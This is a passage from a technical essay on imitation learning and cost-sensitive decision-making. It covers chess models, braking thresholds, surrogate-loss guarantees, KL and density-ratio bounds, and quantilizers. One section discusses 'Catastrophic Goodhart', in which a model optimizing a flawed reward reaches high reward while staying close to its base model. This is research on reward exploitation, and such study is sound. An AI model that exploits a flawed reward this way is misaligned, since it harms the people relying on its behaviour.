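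*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) treats many imitation methods, including GAIL, as games of this kind and shows why it helps to compare whole drives. In one of its examples, a single wrong action at the start sends the learner over a cliff for the rest of the episode. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps and behavior cloning achieves an average error of 0.0001 per step. All of that error could fall on the first step, giving the learner a 10% chance of going over and an average of about 100 steps at the bottom. A method that compares whole episodes also counts those later steps, so the same average error allows only a 0.01% chance of going over and an average of about 0.1 steps at the bottom.

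This guarantee holds, but its strength depends on the scale of the costs. Swamy and colleagues assume that the reward at each step lies between −1 and 1. If a crash has a reward of −1, even a worst-case gap of 0.001 per step allows about one crash in every 1,000 steps.

Guarding against every possible cost function also gives no priority to severe errors. Policy A drives a car that fails to brake in 5% of hazards, while policy B's car often makes harmless slips. Let costs range from zero to one, with zero for correct driving, and assume again that an error doesn't change the situations that follow. The worst cost function for A assigns one to failing to brake, which gives A an average cost of 0.000005 per step. The worst for B assigns one to drifting a few centimeters, which gives B an average of 0.001. By this measure B is about 200 times as bad as A, because the possible cost functions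 include some that assign a small drift at least as high a cost as hitting a child.

*Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* gives an example in which the class contains every cost function with values between −1 and 1. The worst-case gap is then twice the total variation distance, which depends only on how often the learner and the demonstrator do each thing. Taking the worst case over all these costs is therefore another way to compare frequencies.

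Suppose instead that engineers exclude any cost function in which a slip is more than a thousandth as bad as a crash. B's worst case falls to about 0.000001, and B is now the better policy by a factor of five. Setting this limit requires only rough knowledge of the costs, but the engineers could exclude the true cost function by mistake. Ho and Ermon warn that a policy that beats the demonstrator on every remaining cost function would then have no guarantee of doing so on the true one.

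Even with a good class, the comparison covers only average cost. According to the same risk-sensitive work, a learner can nearly match the demonstrator's average cost while the two still differ widely in conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction of episodes.

### Copied blunders in chess

Chess lets researchers measure what happens to human lapses after a model copies them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained 50-million-parameter language models on the written moves of online games, without giving them the rules or a view of the board. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three difficulty levels.

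The important setting was the sampling temperature, which controls how a model chooses among its predictions. At a temperature of one, the model plays each move with the probability it predicted. Near zero, it almost always plays the most probable move. At 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from.

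Zhang and colleagues proved that, at a temperature of one, a perfect copy of a group of players can't beat the best of them, because its average result is the average of theirs. They also showed that a low temperature acts like a majority vote. If 40% of players find the best move in a position and the other 60% divide evenly among six different mistakes, the best move wins the vote with 40% against 10% for each mistake, so the model plays it every time. But if 60% of players make the same mistake in another position, the model makes it every time, which is worse than the players did.

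The vote doesn't depend on how serious a mistake is, but removing scattered errors can matter most where errors do serious damage. Zhang and colleagues had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each move in 100 games by the 1000-rated model. Lowering the temperature raised that chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, from 37.80% to 39.95%, but by more than five points in some positions. They concluded that the model improves a lot in a few positions instead of a little in many. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder, which the vote removes if other players would not have made it.

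The same method works for the driver who looks at a phone 0.1% of the time. Braking is by far the most common response to the child, so a car that always takes the most probable action would never copy the lapse. The method would also correct policy A if A gave braking a 95% probability in every hazard. But if A recognizes 95% of children and confidently mistakes the rest for shadows, lowering the temperature won't make it brake for them.

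Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1500 model failed to improve because its players were too alike. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but the same isn't true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. They found that moves in common positions became less varied as the rating limit rose, which fits the explanation but doesn't establish that the remaining errors were shared. They couldn't measure variety in rarer positions, which include most of the middle of the game.

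Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the vote under ideal conditions in a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented a set of facts and 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest independently of the others. A language model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but only about 20% at a temperature of one. The result depends on independent errors, and Abreu and colleagues point out that real nonexperts often share misconceptions. A model can still surpass its sources in that case if people write more about the subjects they understand.

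*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of errors that a low temperature would keep. The paper studies Maia-2, a model trained to predict the moves of chess players at a given rating, mistakes included. Jiao and colleagues collected more than a million positions in which the model's top choice is a blunder when it imitates the weakest players and the best move when it imitates strong ones. If the model imitated the weakest players and always took the most probable move, it would blunder in all of these positions. Jiao and colleagues selected the positions for this pattern, so the number doesn't show how common shared blunders are.

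The model had the information it needed to avoid these blunders. Jiao and colleagues tested whether simple classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the model's internal activity. Average accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed with the rating the model was imitating. They then retrained only the final layer, which turns this internal activity into moves, using the best move as the correct answer. For the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Training on human games had taught the model to recognize threats but to ignore them when imitating a weak player, and correcting this required labels showing which moves were mistakes.

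## What cost-sensitive learning theory says

Correcting the chess model's blunders required labels that marked the best move in each position. Some problems also come with a table of what each kind of mistake costs. Cost-sensitive learning is the study of how to use such a table to give different errors different penalties. Engineers can train an ordinary model and use the costs only when choosing its actions, or they can build the costs into training. Much of the theory concerns when the first, simpler option is good enough.

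### From a table of costs to a decision

Suppose a car must either brake or continue when there may be a pedestrian on the road. Hitting a pedestrian has a cost of 1,000, a needless stop has a cost of 1, and correct decisions have no cost.

| | Road clear | Pedestrian present |
|---|---|---|
| Car continues | 0 | 1,000 |
| Car brakes | 1 | 0 |

If the probability of a pedestrian is p, then

expected cost of continuing = 1,000 × p

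expected cost of braking = 1 × (1 − p)

Braking is cheaper whenever p is above 1/1001, or about 0.1%. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule. Write C(action, truth) for an entry in the table. The car should brake when p is at least

p* = [C(brake, clear) − C(continue, clear)] / [C(brake, clear) − C(continue, clear) + C(continue, pedestrian) − C(brake, pedestrian)]

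When correct decisions cost nothing, this simplifies to

p* = false-alarm cost / (false-alarm cost + miss cost)

Under this rule, it is often best to act as if something improbable were true. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large credit card transaction even though it is probably legitimate. Multiplying every entry in the table by the same positive number doesn't change which action is best, so the engineers don't need a price in dollars for hitting a pedestrian, only how much worse it is than a needless stop.

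Even a table this small is easy to get slightly wrong. In the one above, a necessary stop has a cost of zero, although it delays the passengers as much as a needless one. Changing that cost to 1 moves the threshold from 1/1001 to 1/1000. Elkan found a similar error in a widely used dataset of German bank loans. In its table, the cost of refusing a customer is 1 if they would have repaid and 0 if they would have defaulted, but refusing leaves the bank with the same amount of money in both cases. The error doesn't change which loans the bank should make, since it should still refuse whenever the chance of default exceeds one in six. But it distorts comparisons between groups of customers. In Elkan's example, one group has a customer for each of the four entries in the table, and the other has four customers who borrow and repay. The bank is 8 units better off with the second group, but the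 table's totals differ by only 6.

With more than two actions, the rule is to pick the action a with the lowest value of

Σ P(y) × C(a, y)

where the sum runs over every possible truth y. For an imitator, y can be the action the human would have taken. Take the racing driver who passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half. A sensible table gives no cost to passing on the left when the human would have gone right, and an enormous cost to going straight in either case. The rule then picks a side, whereas minimizing squared error sent the car into the obstacle. In a task with many steps, the entries should be costs-to-go.

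### An accurate imitator that hits pedestrians

Uniform matching uses no such table, and this can lead to harmful mistakes even when the imitator's probabilities are exactly right. Suppose a human driver sits high enough to see over a parked van, and brakes if and only if there is a pedestrian behind it. The car's camera is lower and shows only the van. There is a pedestrian 10% of the time, so the human brakes in 10% of the recordings, but the images in those recordings look the same as in the others.

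A policy that brakes with a probability of 10% has the lowest log loss. This policy is calibrated, meaning that the human braked in 10% of the scenes where it gives braking a 10% chance. But it brakes at random, regardless of whether anyone is there.

| Policy at the van | Pedestrians hit per 1,000 passes | Needless stops per 1,000 passes | Average cost per pass | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
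| Brakes 10% of the time | 90 | 90 | 90.09 | 0.33 |
| Never brakes | 100 | 0 | 100 | infinite |
| Always brakes | 0 | 900 | 0.9 | infinite |

The policy with the best log loss has about 100 times the cost of always braking. Lowering the sampling temperature, which removed scattered blunders from the chess models, slightly raises the cost here because the most probable action is to continue.

A threshold solves the problem without retraining. The model gives braking a probability of 10%, about 100 times the threshold of 1/1001, so the car should brake every time. This works because the human braked exactly when there was a pedestrian, so the probability of braking is also the probability of a pedestrian. If the human had swerved around half of the pedestrians instead of braking, the model would give braking a probability of only 5%, and recovering the true 10% probability of a pedestrian would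 require knowing about the swerving.

A low threshold also requires accurate estimates of small probabilities. In 10,000 recordings of a scene where the true chance is exactly 1/1001, the human would brake about ten times, but the count could easily be six or fourteen by luck. So near the threshold, the car may make the wrong choice because it has too little data.

### Putting the costs into the training data

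Many learning methods produce only a decision, based on an implicit threshold of one half. Elkan proved a formula for getting cost-sensitive decisions from such a method by changing its training data. To turn a built-in threshold p₀ into a desired threshold p*, multiply the number of negative examples by

[p* / (1 − p*)] × [(1 − p₀) / p₀]

Here the negative examples are the recordings in which the human continued. With p₀ = 1/2 and p* = 1/1001, the factor is 1/1000. The engineers would keep every recording of braking and a random one in 1,000 of the others, or give each of the others a weight of 1/1000. At the van, there were 90 recordings of continuing for every 10 of braking. Now there are effectively 0.09 for every 10, and an imitator trained on this data brakes 99.1% of the time. Its average cost falls from 90 to about 1.8, which is still twice the cost of always braking, because the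 imitator still chooses at random and occasionally continues.

Elkan was nevertheless skeptical of rebalancing. Many Bayesian classifiers model each class separately, so rebalancing changes only their estimates of how common each class is. It also has little effect on how decision trees split the data, though it affects pruning more. When one class is rare, a standard algorithm often prunes the tree to a single node that always predicts the common class, which is useless if missing the rare class is a serious mistake. Elkan recommended training these methods on the original data and then using the estimated probabilities to choose the best decision. This depends on good probability estimates. Naive Bayes, a popular method, tends to give probabilities too close to zero or one, so Elkan suggested finding its threshold by experiment.

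Rebalancing treats every missed pedestrian as equally bad. Zadrozny, Langford and Abe (2003) dealt with costs that differ from one example to the next. Suppose each recorded example has a cost c for getting it wrong. Then

average of (c × error) = (average of c) × (error rate on reweighted data)

where "error" is 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one, and the reweighted data contains each example in proportion to its cost. The identity holds because multiplying an error by c has the same effect on a total as counting the example c times. A learner that minimizes its ordinary error rate on the reweighted data therefore minimizes expected cost on the original data, whatever kind of model it uses.

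The two policies described earlier met a hazard once in every 10,000 steps. Policy A failed to brake for 5% of hazards, and policy B made a harmless slip on 0.1% of ordinary steps. If a crash costs 1,000,000 and a slip costs 1, the average cost per example is about 101, and weighting examples by cost raises hazards from 0.01% of the data to 99%. A's error rate on the reweighted data is 4.95%. Multiplying that by 101 gives an expected cost of 5 per step, the same as before. B's expected cost is 0.001 per step. Weighting the log loss by the same costs gives about 5.1 nats for A and 0.001 for B, so the objective now ranks the two policies correctly.

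The drawback of weighting examples by cost is that training then depends mostly on very few of them. A million steps of driving contain only about 100 hazards. The effective sample size of the weighted data, by a standard measure (the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares), is about 102 examples. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) warn in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* that such a classifier is more likely to overfit, meaning that it learns accidents of those few examples. A very large network can have the opposite problem, since it may fit every example so well that the weights hardly matter.

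A single weight per example also can't make one wrong action count more than another. Raising the weight on the word "kept" in the summary about the landlord's deposit would train the model harder to get that word right, but it would penalize "retained" and "returned" equally. Distinguishing them requires a cost for each possible action, as in the full table.

### When a threshold is enough

Dmochowski and colleagues asked when fitting a model by maximum likelihood (the same as minimizing the log loss) and then applying a threshold works as well as training the model with the costs. The answer depends on whether the set of models the learner can choose from includes one that gives the true probabilities.

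If it does, the maximum-likelihood fit approaches those probabilities as the data grows, and applying the cost-based threshold to them gives the lowest possible expected cost. The same fit works for every cost ratio, and the threshold can differ between situations. For example, the same network could use 1/1001 beside a school and a higher threshold where the only likely obstacle is a cardboard box. Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for a wider family of performance measures in *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics*. When the classifier can take any form, the best one applies a threshold to the true probability, and both thresholding an estimated probability and weighted training approach it given enough data.

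"True" here means true given the information the model receives. The imitator at the van is misspecified as an imitator because it can't copy the human. But its probabilities are not misspecified in Dmochowski and colleagues' sense, because 10% is the correct probability given the camera image. That is why a threshold was enough to minimize its cost.

If the set of models doesn't contain the true probabilities, the best model changes with the cost ratio, and moving the threshold of a single fit is generally not enough. Dmochowski and colleagues showed this with two equally common classes of points on a plane. The positive points center on (0.5, 0), with a variance of 1 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. The negative points center on (0, 0.5), with the variances swapped. Working through the Gaussian formulas, the true log odds that a point is positive are

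½ (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂ + 1)

The boundary between the classes is therefore a curve at almost every cost ratio, but the classifier can only draw a straight line.

The maximum-likelihood line runs at 45 degrees, and changing the threshold slides it sideways without changing its angle. The best angle, however, depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. When false alarms are very harmful, the line should be nearly vertical, so that the classifier labels a point positive only if it is far to the right, where negative points are rare. When misses are very harmful, the line should be nearly horizontal, so that the classifier labels a point negative only if it is far up, where positive points are rare.

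Suppose a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. A natural baseline is to call every point positive, which avoids all misses. Compared with that baseline, the 45-degree line learned by the ordinary fit lowers the expected cost by only about 0.25%, even with the best possible threshold. A horizontal line lowers it by about 5%. Adjusting the ordinary fit's threshold can't produce the horizontal line, because it shifts the line without changing its direction.

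Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025) constructed a starker case in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*. In their example, a straight line gives the best decision at every cost ratio, but the ordinary linear fit finds the best line only when the two errors cost the same. The example is abstract, but it could describe a car's pedestrian sensor. Suppose the sensor's reading averages +s with a pedestrian present and −s on a clear road, with a standard deviation of s. The scale s varies between 0 and 1 from scene to scene, and its value is available to the car. A reading of 0.1 then means an 88% chance of a pedestrian if s is 0.1, but only 55% if s is 1.

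With the costs in the table above, the car should brake unless the reading is below about −3.45 × s. A reading of −0.4 is safe to ignore when s is 0.1, because the chance of a pedestrian is about 0.03%, but the car should brake at the same reading when s is 1, because the chance is then 31%. Because of a symmetry in the data, the ordinary linear fit gives s no weight. Any threshold on its output is therefore a fixed cutoff on the reading, and no fixed cutoff is right for both values of s. Training the same linear model with a cost-weighted hinge loss, which stops penalizing an example once the model is on the correct side by a set margin, recovers the right rule.

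It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Dmochowski and colleagues expected large gains from training with the costs but often found modest ones. On their Gaussian data with ten training points, the ordinary fit was far from the best line, but the cost-sensitive methods couldn't find that line reliably either. With thousands of points they could, but the thresholded fit then had a similar cost because its extra mistakes were mostly low-cost. Among several standard datasets, the advantage of cost-sensitive training was negligible on the small ones and visible on some of the larger ones.

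Their most striking result came from 1,000 loan applicants at a German bank, where the cost of a wrong decision depended on the loan. The thresholded model earned an average of 3.0 Deutsche Marks per applicant, while the model trained with weighted log loss earned 19.8. The difference was statistically significant in a test that compared the models applicant by applicant. But the standard errors of the two averages were 18.1 and 14.7, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

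Finocchiaro and colleagues also found a gap on many standard datasets, particularly with very simple models. A larger network is more likely to be able to represent the true probabilities, which favors the threshold. But Dmochowski and colleagues point out that when the costly cases are few, there may not be enough of them to fit a complex model, however large the dataset is overall. A simpler model then has to trade accuracy on the costly cases against fit to the data as a whole, and training it with the ordinary log loss favors the overall fit.

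### The cost ratios inside an ordinary loss

The log loss has no cost table, but mathematically it is an average over many of them. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, explain the result, whose earliest version dates from 1966. Scale the two costs so that a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. The best threshold is then c itself. Let q be the model's probability of a pedestrian, and let L_c be the cost it incurs by braking whenever q is above c. Any loss that rewards honest probabilities, including the log loss, is equivalent to

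loss = ∫ L_c × w(c) dc

where c runs from 0 to 1 and w(c) is how much weight the loss gives to each cost ratio. For the log loss, w(c) = 1/[c(1 − c)]. If there is a pedestrian, the car misses them at every threshold above q, so the integral is

∫ (1 − c) / [c(1 − c)] dc, from q to 1 = −ln q

which is the log loss. Squared error on the probability, as opposed to the steering angle, has the same weight at every c.

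This explains why a good log loss can coexist with bad decisions. Suppose a pedestrian is present and the model gives that a probability of 1%. The log loss is 4.6 nats, all of it from cost ratios whose thresholds are above 1%. If the car's threshold for braking is 1/1001, it brakes, and the error does no harm. Raising the probability from 1% to 50% would reduce the loss by 3.9 nats without changing that decision. Lowering it from 0.2% to 0.05% adds only 1.4 nats, but the car no longer brakes and hits the pedestrian.

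At any one cost ratio, the only thing that matters about an estimate is which side of the threshold c it falls on. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* gives the exact increase in expected loss from acting on the estimate, compared with the best decision. If η is the true probability, the increase is |η − c| when c lies between η and the estimate, and zero otherwise.

At the van, the true probability is 10% and the threshold is 1/1001, so any estimate below the threshold adds about 0.099 to the expected loss on this scale. Multiplied by 1,001, that is 99.1 in the original units, the difference between never braking and always braking.

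The weights w(c) don't matter if a model gets every probability right, because it then makes the best decision at every cost ratio. If it can't, it has to favor some cost ratios over others, and w(c) determines which. Buja and colleagues note that the log loss puts very heavy weight on cost ratios at both extremes, and that trying to do well at both can produce a model that does poorly at both.

Their remedy, tailoring, is to choose a loss whose weight peaks near the cost ratio of interest. They tried it on data from Hand and Vinciotti in which the true probability rises like a spiral staircase around one corner of a square, so the boundary for each probability threshold is a straight line running in a different direction. Ordinary logistic regression with a threshold of 0.3 drew a line roughly parallel to the 0.5 boundary, while the tailored version came close to the true 0.3 boundary.

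The improvement was smaller on real medical data. Buja and colleagues predicted diabetes in 724 people, using a loss designed for false alarms that count nine times as much as misses. Over repeated random splits of the data, the tailored model did significantly better when false alarms counted 19 times as much, and its advantage was borderline significant at nine times. It did slightly worse when the two errors counted equally. Tailored losses can also be harder to minimize, because they may lose the convex shape that guarantees a single lowest point.

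Tailoring still uses the same weights in every situation, because w(c) depends on the cost ratio and not on what is in front of the car. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance that the shape ahead is a child in one scene and a 1% chance that it is a traffic cone in another. A loss tailored to a threshold of 1/1001 suits the first scene, and one tailored to a much higher threshold suits the second, but no choice of w(c) can distinguish the two scenes.

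Elkan's credit card example shows how much the right threshold for refusing a transaction can vary with its size. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent transaction and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves a transaction, it loses the full amount if the transaction is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 transaction if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 transaction if it is above about 2%. If the fraud model is accurate, the bank can apply a different threshold to each transaction. If it isn't, the large transactions need more weight during training, and those weights have to come from outside the loss function.

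The measures of mismatch used in imitation learning have the same structure. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) shows that a broad class of divergences, including KL and Jensen–Shannon, can be written as weighted averages of how well a classifier could tell two distributions apart under different conditions. In GAIL, the averaged errors are mistaking the learner for the demonstrator and mistaking the demonstrator for the learner.

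### Guarantees for cost-weighted training

Developers rarely minimize the expected cost directly. A small change to a network usually changes none of its decisions, so the cost stays the same and can't be used to work out how to adjust the network. Developers instead minimize a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss, and need some assurance that a low surrogate loss means a low expected cost.

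*Surrogate Losses and Regret Bounds for Cost-Sensitive Classification with Example-Dependent Costs* (Scott, 2011) gives a guarantee for costs that vary by example. One application is deciding whom a charity should ask for money when each letter costs 32 cents. Writing to someone who gives nothing wastes 32 cents, while not writing to someone who would have given $10 loses $9.68. Scott multiplies each example's surrogate loss by the cost of getting that example wrong. If the surrogate is the hinge loss, a classifier's expected cost exceeds the minimum by no more than its expected weighted hinge loss exceeds the minimum for that loss.

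The guarantee for the weighted log loss is weaker. It requires that extreme costs not be too common among examples that look alike to the model. Without further assumptions, the bound on excess cost shrinks at best with the square root of the excess loss, so reducing the excess loss by a factor of 100 reduces the bound by at most a factor of ten. The bound shrinks faster if the two decisions have nearly the same expected cost on only a few examples. An unweighted divergence can also bound the excess cost, but that bound grows with the largest possible cost.

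Scott's bounds compare a classifier with the best possible classifier, which a limited model may never approach. More recent bounds compare it with the best model in the class the developers are using. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) develops these H-consistency bounds, where H is the class of models. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (2025) proves them for cost-weighted versions of the hinge, logistic and exponential losses. Under the paper's conditions, if a model's surrogate loss is close to the lowest the class allows, its expected cost is also close to the lowest the class allows.

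The conditions matter most when the model is badly limited. Finocchiaro and colleagues explain that if the model class doesn't contain the ideal classifier for the surrogate loss, earlier bounds of this kind include an additional term, so a model can reach the lowest surrogate loss available to it without having the lowest cost. They also found that the weighted log loss needs stronger assumptions than the weighted hinge loss, which only requires the model to be on the correct side of the threshold. The weighted log loss still requires it to match a range of probabilities, and a limited model may make worse decisions in order to fit them.

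## When closeness to the demonstrator limits the damage

Developers can weight errors by harm only if someone specifies how harmful each error is. Without that information, they can still measure how closely the learner matches the demonstrator, and a close enough match puts some limit on the harm. Some measures of closeness give a more useful limit than others.

### From a small mismatch to a limit on cost

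Let p be the demonstrator's distribution over whole drives and q the learner's, and suppose that every drive has a cost between zero and some maximum C. The total variation distance between them is

TV = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

This is also the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any single event. The learner's extra cost can't exceed C times this distance:

E_learner[c] − E_demonstrator[c] = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] c(x) ≤ C × TV

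To see why, we can ignore the drives that the learner makes less often than the demonstrator, since they only lower the sum, and give every other drive the maximum cost. The learner's excess probability on those other drives adds up to exactly TV.

Behavior cloning minimizes a KL divergence instead, but Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures. For either direction of KL,

TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

so the extra cost is at most C × √(KL / 2). With a maximum cost of 1,000,000 and a KL divergence of 0.000001, an extremely close match, the guarantee is only that the extra cost is at most about 707 per drive. Because of the square root, reducing that limit by a factor of ten requires reducing the divergence by a factor of 100.

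The limit of 707 is for the worst case, a demonstrator who already crashes half the time. If the demonstrator instead crashes once in a million drives, for an average cost of 1, the same forward KL limits the learner to about 3.1 crashes per million drives, an extra cost of about 2.1. The guarantee is therefore much stronger when the demonstrator is careful, but developers can use the stronger guarantee only if they know how often the demonstrator crashes.

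The divergence must also be measured over the whole drive, and the divergences at individual steps add up. A forward KL of 0.000001 at each of 1,000 decisions comes to 0.001 for the drive, which raises the limit from Pinsker's inequality to about 22,400.

### A better guarantee for cloning

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, removed the square root for one kind of demonstrator. They stated their results in rewards, but the results apply equally to costs. If the demonstrator is deterministic and the total cost of a drive lies between zero and R, then

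extra cost ≤ 4R × H², where H² = Σ [√p(x) − √q(x)]²

H² is the squared Hellinger distance, which is never larger than the KL divergence. So at a KL divergence of 0.000001 and a maximum cost of 1,000,000, the extra cost is at most 4.

The proof counts drives in which the learner and the demonstrator disagree at least once. Until the first disagreement, the learner meets exactly the situations the demonstrator would have met, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same whichever of them is driving. A drive with a disagreement adds at most R to the damage, however many mistakes follow. Earlier analyses also multiplied by the number of steps to allow for errors that compound over an episode.

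Foster and colleagues then worked out how many recordings this takes. Suppose the learner chooses among N candidate policies by minimizing the log loss on n recorded drives. With probability at least 1 − δ,

extra cost ≤ 8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

With a million candidate policies, 95% confidence and a maximum cost of 1,000,000, the bound is about 140 million divided by n. With 100,000 recorded drives, developers could guarantee an extra cost of at most 1,400 per drive. They would need 140 million drives to guarantee at most 1. Real networks can represent far more than a million policies. For one family of linear policies, Foster and colleagues showed that the number of adjustable parameters replaces the logarithm, up to smaller factors.

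The guarantee requires the candidate policies to include the demonstrator's, so it doesn't cover a car whose brakes are too weak to copy the human. More recordings can't remove an error that comes from the learner's limits. Foster and colleagues also gave bounds for misspecified learners but left a thorough study of such learners to later work.

If the demonstrator sometimes acts at random, the bound has an additional term that shrinks only with the square root of the number of recordings. Its size depends on how much those random choices affect the expected outcome. The term is zero for a racing driver who passes an obstacle on the left or the right with equal safety, but not for a driver who sometimes looks at a phone instead of braking.

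Foster and colleagues varied episode length in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. As their theory predicted, the imitator's shortfall didn't grow with episode length once they rescaled the rewards. They also proved that when the reward at each step can be as high as 1, no imitation method can improve on their deterministic bound in general by more than a constant factor. This holds even if the learner can keep asking the demonstrator what to do. Their proof uses a problem with two situations, two actions and two candidate policies, in which the learner doesn't know which of two reward functions is real.

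### When costs have no maximum

Both guarantees depend on the maximum possible damage and become useless if that maximum is enormous. A related problem arises in language model training, where developers often train a model to score highly on a learned reward function while a KL penalty keeps it close to the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether the penalty also limits the damage from errors in the reward function.

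Whether closeness to the demonstrator limits the damage depends on how quickly extreme rewards become improbable. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a threshold t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential in t. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, another model can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

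Their construction works just as well for costs. Start with the demonstrator's distribution of costs per drive and choose a high threshold t. Let the learner have the same distribution, except that it exceeds t with probability b/t. Those drives cost more than t each, so they add at least b to the average. They add roughly

(b/t) × ln [1 / P_demonstrator(cost > t)]

to the reverse KL. For heavy-tailed costs, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so this term goes to zero as the threshold rises, while the extra cost remains.

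Suppose the demonstrator's cost exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1, so its average cost is 2. As the threshold t grows, the learner's chance of exceeding it can fall slightly more slowly than 1/t. The learner's average cost then rises even as the divergence approaches zero.

| Threshold | Demonstrator's chance of exceeding it | Learner's chance of exceeding it | Reverse KL (nats) | Learner's average cost |
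|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.0013 | 22 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0000003 | 202 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻¹² | 0.00000000004 | 2,002 |

Kwa and colleagues also proved that when the distribution of the demonstrator's harm has light tails, a small reverse KL keeps the model's average harm close to the demonstrator's. For example, if the demonstrator's harm exceeds x with probability e^(−x), its average is 1, and a reverse KL of 0.0013 limits the model's average to at most about 1.05.

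Behavior cloning lacks even this protection, because it minimizes forward KL. With the same light-tailed demonstrator, suppose each of the learner's drives has a one-in-10,000 chance of a cost above a million. The learner's average cost is then about 101. The reverse KL is about 100 nats, but the forward KL is only 0.0001, because the demonstrator almost never has such a drive. Limiting forward KL therefore doesn't limit the average of any cost that has no maximum.

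Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. For example, one model's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal. This is reassuring about those reward models but isn't evidence about how harm is distributed. Kwa and colleagues note that financial returns are heavy-tailed, and that capping a stock-trading agent's reward would give it no incentive to take huge losses into account. Capping the harm counted in a safety guarantee has the same drawback, since the guarantee then wouldn't reflect how bad the worst accidents are.

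### Limiting how much more likely any behavior becomes

A limit on the density ratio avoids these problems. Suppose no drive is more than K times as likely under the learner as under the demonstrator:

q(x) ≤ K × p(x) for every x

Multiplying both sides by the cost of each drive and adding them up gives

E_learner[c] ≤ K × E_demonstrator[c]

This holds for every cost function without negative values, whether or not it has a maximum. If the demonstrator crashes on one drive in a million and K is 2, the learner crashes on at most two drives in a million. The learner also never does anything that the demonstrator never does. In the first row of the table above, the learner exceeds the threshold a million times as often as the demonstrator, so any reasonable K would rule out that learner.

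No weaker condition gives the same guarantee. If even one kind of drive were more than K times as likely, a cost function that counted only that kind of drive would break the limit.

The ratio has to hold for whole drives, because ratios at individual steps multiply. If each of 1,000 actions is 1% more likely, the whole sequence can be about 21,000 times as likely.

A density-ratio limit also requires a learner that can do what the demonstrator usually does. Christiano's block-stacking robot can't, so the limit favors the same bad policy as reverse KL. Always dropping the blocks satisfies the limit for K = 20 and does exactly 20 times as much harm as the human, while stacking them slowly has an infinite ratio.

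Jessica Taylor designed an agent called a quantilizer around this kind of limit for a 2016 workshop. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the agent starts with a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a human would take each one. It ranks the actions by an imperfect measure of how good they are, then picks at random from the best ones. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10% of the base distribution, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely, and the expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution. A 0.01-quantilizer picks from the top 1%, and its expected harm is at most 100 times as high.

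For example, a car could sample 1,000 ways of crossing a junction from human driving, rank them by travel time, and choose at random among the fastest 100. If human drivers cause a collision at one junction in 100,000, the car would cause one at no more than about one in 10,000. It could reach that limit if all the collisions came from the fastest maneuvers. According to MIRI, Taylor proved that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

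Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly over repeated decisions. A car that quantilizes separately at ten junctions can make a particular combination of maneuvers up to ten billion times as likely, which matters if the combination causes harm that no single maneuver would. Quantilizing the whole route keeps the factor at ten but gives the car less freedom to improve at each junction. Some ordinary actions also carry both large risks and large benefits, and a quantilizer can multiply the risk by ten without multiplying the benefit.

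### Acts that are improbable but not ruled out

A quantilizer's guarantee is relative to its base distribution. In practice this would usually be a model of human behavior trained with the log loss, which does not limit the density ratio. Suppose the model has a 0.01% chance of an act that no human would ever take. Compared with a perfect copy, this adds only

−ln(0.9999) ≈ 0.0001 nats

to the log loss in that situation, although the density ratio is infinite. If the act costs 1,000,000, the model's expected cost in that situation is 100, compared with zero for the human. A 0.01-quantilizer built on this model could take the act 1% of the time, at an expected cost of 10,000.

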